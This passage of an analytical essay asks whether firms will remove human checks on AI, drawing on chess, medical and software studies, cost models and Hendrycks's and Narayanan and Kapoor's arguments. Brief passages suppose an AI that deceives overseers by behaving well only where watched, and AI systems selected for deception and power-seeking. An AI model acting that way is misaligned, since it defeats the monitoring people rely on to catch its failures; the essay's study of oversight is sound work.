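With a gap of 750 Elo points, the weaker side's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>1.875</sup>), or about 1.3 percent, equivalent to roughly one draw in every 38 games and no wins. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, and Anicker gives an estimate of 3642 for the best engine in April 2025, a gap of 760.

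The two ratings are on different scales, however, because people earn theirs against other people and engines earn theirs mostly against other engines. An Elo rating only predicts results within the group of players that produced it, so the 1.3 percent figure illustrates the formula and is not a measured result.

The gap in playing strength between people and engines also doesn't show whether a person can help an engine. The amateurs who won the 2005 tournament with engines would have lost almost every game against those same engines. A weaker partner can help as long as it makes different mistakes from the stronger one and someone can tell whose move is better.

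### Where the comparison holds

Chess supports the first premise by showing that people can be useful beside a machine for years and then stop being useful, without getting any worse at their work. Cowen imagined someone who trains to help a computer read medical scans and adds value for thirteen years. Each year it takes longer to improve on the computer, until one day the person can no longer add anything. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, also expects a period in many fields when people and AI do best together, followed by one in which AI alone is best at questions of fact. He expects value judgements to remain with people.

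The change can also be hard to notice. In 2016, readers of a chess website disagreed about whether the correspondence world champion was contributing anything, although every move was on record and every game had a result. A hospital or an insurance company may not learn for years whether a decision was right, so it could take much longer to notice the change.

Chess is unusually easy for machines because its goal never changes, its rules are complete, and a program can generate unlimited practice games. When a commenter objected that results from such games do not carry over to all human work, Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when the results favoured people. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it does not answer the objection. Experiments in medicine or law are needed to show whether people still improve AI's results in those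 fields.

A bad move in chess also harms nobody outside the game. The centaur's value depends only on its average results, so chess has no equivalent of the forged letter that the invoice clerk might catch. Even if adding a person no longer helps a chess engine win, a person working alongside an AI in a hospital might still be worth having, because one rare error there can kill.

### Lost usefulness without lost control

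Chess gives little support to the third premise, that people's control depends on being useful. Engines now play better than people, but people still run the sport and decide its rules. The correspondence federation has tried a tournament with imposed openings, which make draws less likely, according to a post by Jef Kaan in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*. Players in Kaan's thread *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess* discuss starting without one of White's pawns, penalties for repeating a position, and a trial in which Black may not castle on the king's side but wins if the game is drawn.

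Human chess also has more players and spectators than ever, as Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, and Anicker describes new tournaments, larger prizes and a growing online audience. Spectators want to see people struggle and make mistakes, and an engine's on-screen evaluation shows them each mistake as it happens.

People did lose authority as judges of chess positions. Commentators at the 2013 world championship worked without engines. From 2014, broadcasts showed a bar with the engine's evaluation, and commentators now tend to withdraw an opinion that conflicts with it. They can switch the engine off, but they can no longer judge whether it is right. This does little harm in chess, because engines only recommend moves and have no power over anything else, but it would be a serious loss of oversight in a factory or an army.

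*Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) argues that this happy outcome depends on spectators paying for chess, which makes the sport follow their taste. In an ordinary market, buyers often don't know or care how a supplier works. The post describes a hypothetical industry that labels data for AI systems, in which human supervision adds 10 percent to costs. One company replaces its supervisors with AI and sells labels of the same quality for less. Even if most buyers boycott the company, the few that still buy from it have lower costs and can eventually undercut the rest. Unlike a chess federation, the market therefore favors companies that drop human supervision.

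The example assumes that buyers can judge quality without spending time or money, and it leaves out rare failures that nobody foresees. The saving may also be too small to matter. If labels make up 5 percent of a buyer's costs, labels that are 9 percent cheaper reduce those costs by less than half a percent. Still, the post identifies a real difference, and a version of it exists within chess. People remain at the centre of the game in ordinary tournaments, which ban engines, and on websites that use software to detect players who cheat with them. Correspondence chess allows engines, so people have become nearly irrelevant to the result, and some of the stronger players are leaving. A chess federation can keep people in the game by disqualifying anyone who uses an engine, but a company that keeps its human checks can't disqualify a competitor that drops them.

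## Whether people still improve AI's results outside chess

A company that drops a human check loses whatever the check added to its results. To measure that, an experiment has to compare AI working alone with AI working with a person. Many studies instead compare people with and without AI help, which measures how much AI improves people's results. A doctor using AI can be much more accurate than a doctor without it, yet less accurate than the AI alone.

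### Experiments up to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. To compare results from very different tasks, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

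People and AI together did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a small effect by the usual standards.

Whether AI or people did better alone matters more than the averages for the first premise, that AI alone does at least as well as AI with a person. When AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54), but when people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), and did better on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain comes from only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

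One set of experiments in the collection used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people were right 55 percent of the time. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy to 69 percent, which was still lower than the AI's accuracy alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

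In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Most human checks also work this way, so the results are relevant to oversight, but they provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but again the gain could be due to chance. The collection also leaves out any task that people or AI cannot do alone.

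*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly tested classifiers, which sort things into categories. A person can question a language model about its answer, but a bird classifier gives only a label and perhaps a confidence score.

### Teams with language models

Conversation may make a large difference to whether people improve AI's results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how well 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models from 2024. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. The stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 71 percent alone, and people working with it scored higher. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 39 percent alone but still raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage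 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice from an AI but could not reply. People with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This fits the idea that conversation helps people find mistakes, although the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

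People also improved on AI at ordering stock for a shop in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). A language model received a recommendation from a standard ordering formula and proposed its own order. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants read the proposal and made the final decision. They scored 0.534 on a scale based on profit, compared with 0.482 for the AI alone and 0.466 for people who had only the formula. People were particularly useful when the AI failed to detect that an order had been lost and would never arrive.

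In another version of the game, the AI placed the orders and people gave it strategic guidance every four periods. This version scored 0.464, so people over the loop added nothing, although people in the loop did improve results. Firms that want some human involvement at low cost would probably prefer occasional guidance, even though it didn't help here. But the experiment used only three products, and people who know the business might give better guidance.

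A broader test found almost no benefit from combining people's answers with an AI's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini and to people recruited online. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of the questions and the majority of the human raters on 49.9 percent. Software that chose between the two answers according to how confident each side was reached 69.3 percent, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone.

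Even perfect choices could not have added much, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. The software found few of those questions, since the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. The raters also weren't experts. A historian might correct more of an AI's mistakes about history than a random participant would, but a company that relies on such corrections has to employ historians.

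### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Experts do not always do better with AI either. *When Humans Add Negative Value* (Nielsen, 2025) describes a study of difficult diagnoses in which doctors were right about 76 percent of the time with or without ChatGPT, while ChatGPT alone was right over 92 percent of the time. However, ChatGPT worked from case descriptions, and in a hospital someone first has to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

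Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at why AI help may fail. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions they were looking for have no definitive test.

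Although the AI was a 2019 model that used only the image, its predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw these predictions moved their own estimates closer to the AI's, but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4 percent.

The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition. They made the estimates worse when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. In simplified form, their model is

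$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \text{AI evidence} + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

where the AI evidence measures how far the AI's prediction raises or lowers the odds. Someone who weighed both correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1, provided that they measured the AI evidence correctly. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's image and estimates a 50 percent chance of the condition. The AI analyses the same shadow and estimates 30 percent. Since the AI is usually more accurate, the radiologist should probably lower the estimate. But 30 percent is well above the usual 10, so a radiologist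 who treats it as independent evidence will instead raise the estimate, to about 59 percent with the weights above.

A radiologist who made only the first mistake would still benefit from the AI, but less than they could. The second mistake can make the AI's help harmful. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, because radiologists make both mistakes, most cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions.

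The experiment only partly supports the first premise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an ideal combination of the radiologist's and the AI's estimates would have scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, so the radiologists did know something useful. Better training, or software that combines the two estimates, might achieve some of that improvement.

### Breast cancer screening

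Radiologists and AI have also worked together on real patients. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or screening with AI support. In the AI group, the program scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

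Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group. It correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that such cancers did not become much more common with AI.

The trial was large and randomized, so it is strong evidence that AI can improve screening and save radiologists' time. But at least one radiologist read every examination in both groups, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done alone.

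A study in Stockholm comes closer. More than 55,500 women had their mammograms read by two radiologists and by an AI, so the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found. Medical Xpress (2023) gives the number of cancers:

| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

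The first radiologist added 15 cancers to the AI's total, or about 6 percent, and the second added another eight. By this measure, the radiologists still improved the AI's results. However, any one reader could send an examination to a conference for discussion, so an extra reader could hardly reduce the number of cancers found. Any harm from an extra reader would show up in false alarms and working time. Because of the conference, the AI also did not make the final decision even when it was the only first reader.

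In a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent compared with standard reading of the same mammograms, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the approach found 15 percent more cancers but also called back nearly 15 percent more women for further tests. Radiologists therefore seem to add little on the easy mammograms, which are the majority. The trial doesn't show what would happen if they stopped reading the difficult ones too.

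Hospitals elsewhere can't assume they would get the same results. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own. The average score was 0.89 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, but they estimated that the score in a new study could fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort examinations, but not to replace radiologists.

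### Why the results differ

People can help an AI that is better than they are if they have information it lacks, as the radiologists did with patients' clinical histories. Privacy rules and practical difficulties had kept those histories out of the AI's training data, but a program can use them. A hospital that gives a newer AI access to its records may therefore remove much of the radiologist's advantage, even if the AI is no better at reading images.

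Some knowledge is harder to give to an AI because nobody has written it down. A shop owner may have heard that the school next door is about to close, but not think to tell the AI until it proposes an order for September. An experiment that gives people and AI the same written question leaves out the advantage people get from such knowledge, so it may understate what they contribute at work.

To improve an AI's results, people need both useful knowledge and the ability to recognise when the AI is wrong, as with chess engines. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on nearly 4,000 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Panels of three people were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and a version of the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The people were right and the AI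 wrong on 12.7 percent, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 percent.

The people's own answers came from panels that had not seen the AI's suggestions. When raters saw three possible answers from the AI, with reasons, they corrected it less often, and the panels' accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. The result was similar when Google's Gemini split a question into parts and filled in most of them. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove the help caused the decline. Xu and colleagues saw a related pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, but did not clearly improve where they were wrong.

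This is a problem for anyone who wants people to check AI. People who haven't seen the AI's answer are useful as a check because they make different mistakes from the AI, but they are slow and often wrong. Once they see its answer, they are quicker to agree with it, even when they shouldn't. The conversations Riedl and Weidmann studied suggest that this mistaken agreement is avoidable, at least with older models and questions that have a clear answer.

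Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its results on cancers found between screenings in January 2026. The chest X-ray model was already several years old when the radiologists' results appeared. A stronger AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct, and the experiments up to 2023 suggest that people make the results worse once the AI is better than they are. But newer models can explain their outputs and answer questions, which may help people contribute for longer.

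Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI models scored below 70 percent, because a nearly perfect AI would have left people nothing to add. Their 12.7 percent is therefore probably higher than the share of mistakes people could correct in work that AI already does well. The first premise is well supported for narrow decisions where the AI is clearly better and has all the relevant information, but much less so for work where people know things the AI does not or can question the AI before they decide.

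### Rare and deliberate failures

Nearly all of these studies measure average accuracy, which is weak evidence of how well a check guards against rare, serious harm. At the invoice company, approving the forged letter would count as one error among thousands, the same as a mistake that costs $200 to fix.

Most experiments are also too small to include such a failure. If one case in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 324 patients has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 4,000 questions has about a 33 percent chance. If the failure never comes up, a study cannot show whether people would have caught it, and it could find that they add nothing even if they would have.

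Deliberate failures are harder still to study this way. A fraudster looks for the kind of letter that the AI accepts, so past invoices are little help in predicting the next attack. An AI system that was trying to deceive its overseers might likewise behave well in ordinary cases and badly only where it expected to succeed. Researchers have to create such cases themselves, so the results depend on how well the cases imitate a real attempt.

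The study by Shi and colleagues partly tests this, because it includes deceptive AI behaviour and plans that would be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. The panels recognised 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, and 81.2 and 84.9 percent with the two kinds of AI help, although the help made them better at recognising safe plans. For a company that counts only correct answers, that improvement could make up for the missed unsafe plans, but letting an unsafe plan go ahead may do far more damage than stopping a safe one. The raters also knew they were there to judge the plans, so they may have paid closer attention than people who approve plans all day at work.

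## Why firms remove human checks

The second premise of the argument is that competing organisations will remove people from steps where they check an AI's work. A firm may drop a check that improves its results if the check costs too much or holds up the rest of the work. For example, a hospital might decide that its radiologists cost too much, even if it knows they find cancers the AI misses.

### How faster AI makes a check expensive

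Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the work and one for a person to check it. AI then does the work 10 times faster, in 0.9 hours, but the check still takes an hour. The whole job now takes 1.9 hours, and the check has gone from a tenth of that time to more than half.

The general rule comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was concerned with how much a computer gains from extra processors if they can share only part of a calculation. Let a job take time *T*, and let *p* be the share of it that becomes *s* times faster. The new time is (1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup of the whole job, a formula now known as Amdahl's law:

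$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). In the example *p* is 0.9, so the job can never become more than 10 times faster, however good the AI is.

A firm can skip a check, unlike a computer, which has to do all its sequential steps. The table shows what the firm gains by skipping checks.

| Speed of the AI | Job with the check | Job without it | Gain from dropping the check |
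|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 0.009 hours | 112 times faster |

Suppose a human check takes *c* hours, and AI does the rest of the work, which originally took *w* hours, *s* times as fast. Dropping the check then makes the whole job 1 + *sc*/*w* times as fast. This gain grows as the AI gets faster, even if the person checks exactly as well as before.

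The saving is still one hour in every row, and whether an hour matters depends on the business. A company that pays its invoices once a month gains little by finishing an hour earlier, but a software company trying to launch a product before a rival may gain a lot. A firm that wants to do 100 times as many jobs could keep its checks by hiring 100 times as many checkers, but it would be competing with firms that pay only for the AI.

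Firms can't drop every human step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work with AI agents and assumes that the unfamiliar part of a task stays slow because a person has to think it through. Extra agents don't speed that part up, although they let people take on more routine problems in the same time. The paper's simulations illustrate this model but don't test it. If the model is right, a firm that removed the person would have no finished work to sell. Amdahl's law gives firms a reason to remove people, but it doesn't show that the process would work without them.

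### Where the time goes in software

AI has sped up programming more than most work, so the bottleneck should be visible there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools saved 180 percent more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software.

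The gap between coding and releases is slightly smaller than it looks. The 180 percent increase in coding includes changes by autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those changes, the increase is 140 percent, still far more than the increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps that follow the coding, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, where the AI's output *A* and human effort *H* count equally, the final output is

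$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *H* stays the same, doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21 percent, and even unlimited growth in *A* raises it by only 26 percent. A manager in this position gains little from better AI until the human steps change.

Human checks may be only a small part of the delay, though. Developers also have to test a product, polish it and work out what customers want. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in usage. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers had yet to discover them.

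Managers can also ease a bottleneck without removing anyone. According to Eastwood, Demirer suggests moving staff to the later stages, where they would strengthen the checks. The article also suggests using AI to cut the red tape around approvals, which could weaken the checks.

### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a company that sells software to businesses to track 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed in a month. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. The researchers link an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but cannot tell how much of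 the rest AI caused.

The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share with at least one human reviewer fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI reviewer rose from 19 to 84 percent. People commented on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without commenting.

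Because the total number of changes had tripled, these figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many as before. But the number that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The company had measured its progress by counting completed changes, whether or not anyone had read the code. Late in the period, it began to approve some changes automatically.

The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, as one would expect if the missing reviews had rarely caught anything. On this evidence, the company may have been right to stop paying for them. But developers only undo mistakes they notice, so a security hole that nobody has found yet would not appear in the figures. He and colleagues warn that their measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company gave its staff unlimited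 use of AI tools, so other firms may be changing more slowly.

Data from other projects are less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people continued to review about 80 percent of the changes written without AI. The typical gap in review rates between these and AI-written changes was eight percentage points, and it disappeared after weighting by contributor. For developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50 percent before such agents were in use, and it then fell below 30 percent. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79 percent of the accepted changes that people made with AI had received no outside review or comment.

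An automated check does not necessarily replace the human one, and can even give people more to do. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

### Losses that fall on other people

The software company's customers might have wanted more review than the company was willing to pay for. A firm compares the cost of a check with its own potential losses, but other people may bear most of the harm.

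Suppose that AI gets 1 percent of cases wrong and a person would catch half of those errors, at a cost of $20 per case. An error costs the firm $2,000, while the total loss, including what customers and strangers suffer, is $10,000. Ignoring any correct cases that the person spoils, the check is worth

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$2{,}000 = \$10$$

to the firm and

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$50$$

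to society as a whole. The firm saves $10 per case by dropping the check, and society loses $30.

The firm stops gaining from the check once the error rate falls below 2 percent, but society would want to keep it until the rate reaches 0.4 percent. If the AI steadily improves, firms will go without the check for a period when society still needs it. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the check costs $20 but is worth only $1 to the firm and $5 to society, so dropping it is right for both. Opposing the removal of any human check would therefore mean supporting some that cost more than the harm they prevent.

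People who have few errors to correct may also get worse at catching them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, and reviews evidence that people lose skills they no longer practise. In the example, if the person catches only a fifth of the errors, the check is worth just $20 to society, exactly its cost, even at an error rate of 1 percent. A firm that lets its checks decay this way can then truthfully say they are not worth keeping. The paper recommends training and rotating the people who check, which would raise the cost above $20.

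The calculation changes again if errors are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas human clerks make different mistakes at different times. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 cases a year. In one year out of 1,000, a shared fault ruins all of them, and in the other years nothing goes wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1 percent.

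At $10,000 each, 100,000 errors would cost $1 billion. But when everything fails at once, there may be nobody left to repair the damage and no other firm to turn to, so suppose the loss is $10 billion. Averaged over all years, that loss is $100 per case. A check that stops the failure half the time is worth $50 per case, again more than it costs.

A firm worth $50 million cannot lose more than $50 million, however much damage it causes. The human check is worth 25 cents per case to the firm's owners, so they have almost no financial reason to pay for it. This is the weakest point in the view that firms will protect safety out of self-interest. The argument assumes that the person checking can catch such damaging failures, and average results do not show whether they can.

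### Competition as natural selection

Even a firm that cares about other people's losses may not last if its rivals don't care. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how this could happen. At first, people carefully check what the AI produces. After months or years without a correction, firms remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". They then give the AI vaguer tasks, such as designing a new marketing campaign based on earlier successes, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to make these changes lose out to their competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and predicts that people may struggle to keep control of the resulting system of competing AIs.

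Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks applies them to AI systems, but they can also hold for ways of running a firm. Some firms use more human checks than others, firms tend to keep their habits or copy those of successful rivals, and firms with fewer checks may grow faster.

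Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, gives firms advice that fits this prediction. MIT Sloan published an excerpt from his 2026 book as *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*. In it, he writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made, though he says this does not apply to all decisions. The excerpt offers no data on which firms fell behind. Still, if many managers follow his advice, human checks will disappear faster than they would if careful firms had to go bankrupt first.

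Without such imitation, selection can be slow. Suppose careful and careless firms each start with half of a market. The careful ones grow by 8 percent a year and the careless ones by 10 percent. After ten years, the careful firms still have 45 percent of the market. If the careless firms grow by 28 percent a year instead, the careful ones have 15 percent after ten years and less than 1 percent after thirty. The outcome depends on how much the checks slow a firm down. By Amdahl's law, they may slow it very little today but a great deal once AI is faster.

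Selection can also favour careful firms. If careless firms grow by 10 percent a year but more than 1.8 percent of them go bankrupt each year through unchecked errors, careful firms growing by 8 percent will gradually take over the market. Hendrycks's own example of Internet Explorer illustrates this. Microsoft gave the browser a large advantage by making it hard to avoid, but people still left it for competitors, partly because of its reputation for security problems.

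His example of AI research supports the opposite conclusion. The chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to deep learning because it performed better, though it gave them less ability to see what their systems were doing. A deep learning program learns from data, and nobody fully understands the result. Any developer who refused to switch would have fallen behind. Users could see that a browser was crashing or getting infected, but they could not see that a chess program had become harder to understand, and most had no reason to care.

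Hendrycks also argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, which deceive people and seek power. The second premise requires only his earlier claim that competition favours firms that delegate more. Both claims depend on competition continuing, and he accepts that "unprecedented" global coordination could stop it.

### Why careless AI may be bad business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think much more ordinary measures would be enough. They expect that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that more and more human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They think market forces will drive most of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

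Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations learn from AI's failures and trust it with important decisions only after it has worked well on less important ones. One example of such a failure is a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the facts it used to predict sepsis was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it.

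They accept that competition can make firms careless, and list American industries where it did, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing factories. In each case, they argue, companies could leave other people to bear the costs of poor safety, and the race ended when regulation made the companies pay. In the example above, a rule that made the firm pay the full $10,000 for each error would raise the check's value to the firm from $10 to $50, so the firm would keep it.

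Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which was notorious for lax safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only a handful of companies, and Waymo may have won partly for other reasons. But they show that a slower, more careful firm can beat its rivals when regulators can take away a licence.

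Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where companies copied each other's recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, people can usually find out whose product failed. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies rarely have to pay for it. AI will be used in both kinds of industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for regulators to gather evidence early. They acknowledge that regulators might act too late if firms adopted AI very quickly, but say firms had not yet done so in consequential work.

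Events in software have weakened that reassurance. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent over the study's 28 months, with most of the rise after the June 2025 goal. Much of that code may be harmless, but the company reorganised an important human check within months, and no regulator was likely to notice.

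### Which checks survive

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a person who has to approve every AI decision will usually either start approving decisions without really checking them or lose out to a less safe alternative, which is close to what Hendrycks predicts. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard approving every decision as an extreme form of oversight. They expect firms to use audits, automatic limits, and monitoring that calls in a person only when something unusual happens.

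Such methods avoid much of the delay. In the example of the ten-hour job with AI that works 100 times faster, if a person spends an hour checking one job in every 20, the average job takes 0.14 hours of work and checking, compared with 1.09 hours when a person checks them all. If the person catches half of the errors in the jobs they check, they will almost certainly miss an error that occurs only once, such as a single forged letter. But if the same fault affects 100 jobs, there is a 92 percent chance that they find it at least once. Checking a sample is therefore a way to discover a correlated failure that takes little of people's time, as long as the failure unfolds slowly enough for someone to stop it and the AI doesn't behave differently in the jobs that people check.

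Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case when errors are frequent and easy to trace to the firm. They are probably right that few businesses will keep using an AI system that loses money or injures customers. But their market argument is about AI that makes many mistakes, while the first premise is about AI that makes fewer than people do. As errors become rarer, a firm has less reason of its own to keep a person watching for them. Hendrycks's account is more convincing when errors are rare, especially for a failure that happens once in decades and harms people who never dealt with the firm.

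Rules could still keep those checks in place, but they have to bind the relevant firms. Narayanan and Kapoor, who exclude military AI from their analysis, doubt that countries will race to deploy unsafe civilian AI, because most accidents would harm the country that allowed them. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. However, a country that requires human checks slows its own firms, and the slowdown grows with the speed of the AI. With AI that works 100 times faster, requiring a person to check every job would make firms in the example about 12 times slower than unregulated foreign competitors. Requiring a check on one job in 20 would make them about 1.6 times slower.

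## What AI companies have handed over in their own research

AI companies should feel the pressures behind the first two premises before anyone else. They can use their strongest models before the public can, much of their work is software, and each wants to build the next model first. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has written that an early advantage could turn "into a durable lead in AI itself" once AI helps build its successors. A company that believes this has a strong reason to remove any step that slows it down.

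Most of the evidence comes from the companies. They choose what to publish, and they have reasons both to exaggerate what their AI can do and to play down its risks.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. They distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They consider handoff complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any part of that work. A company could hand over all of the work and still keep every human check, so it matters which of these activities a statistic describes.

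### Doing the work

Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software before February 2025, when the company released its programming tool Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September it wrote over 90 percent, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026), which is based on a filing the company made before selling shares.

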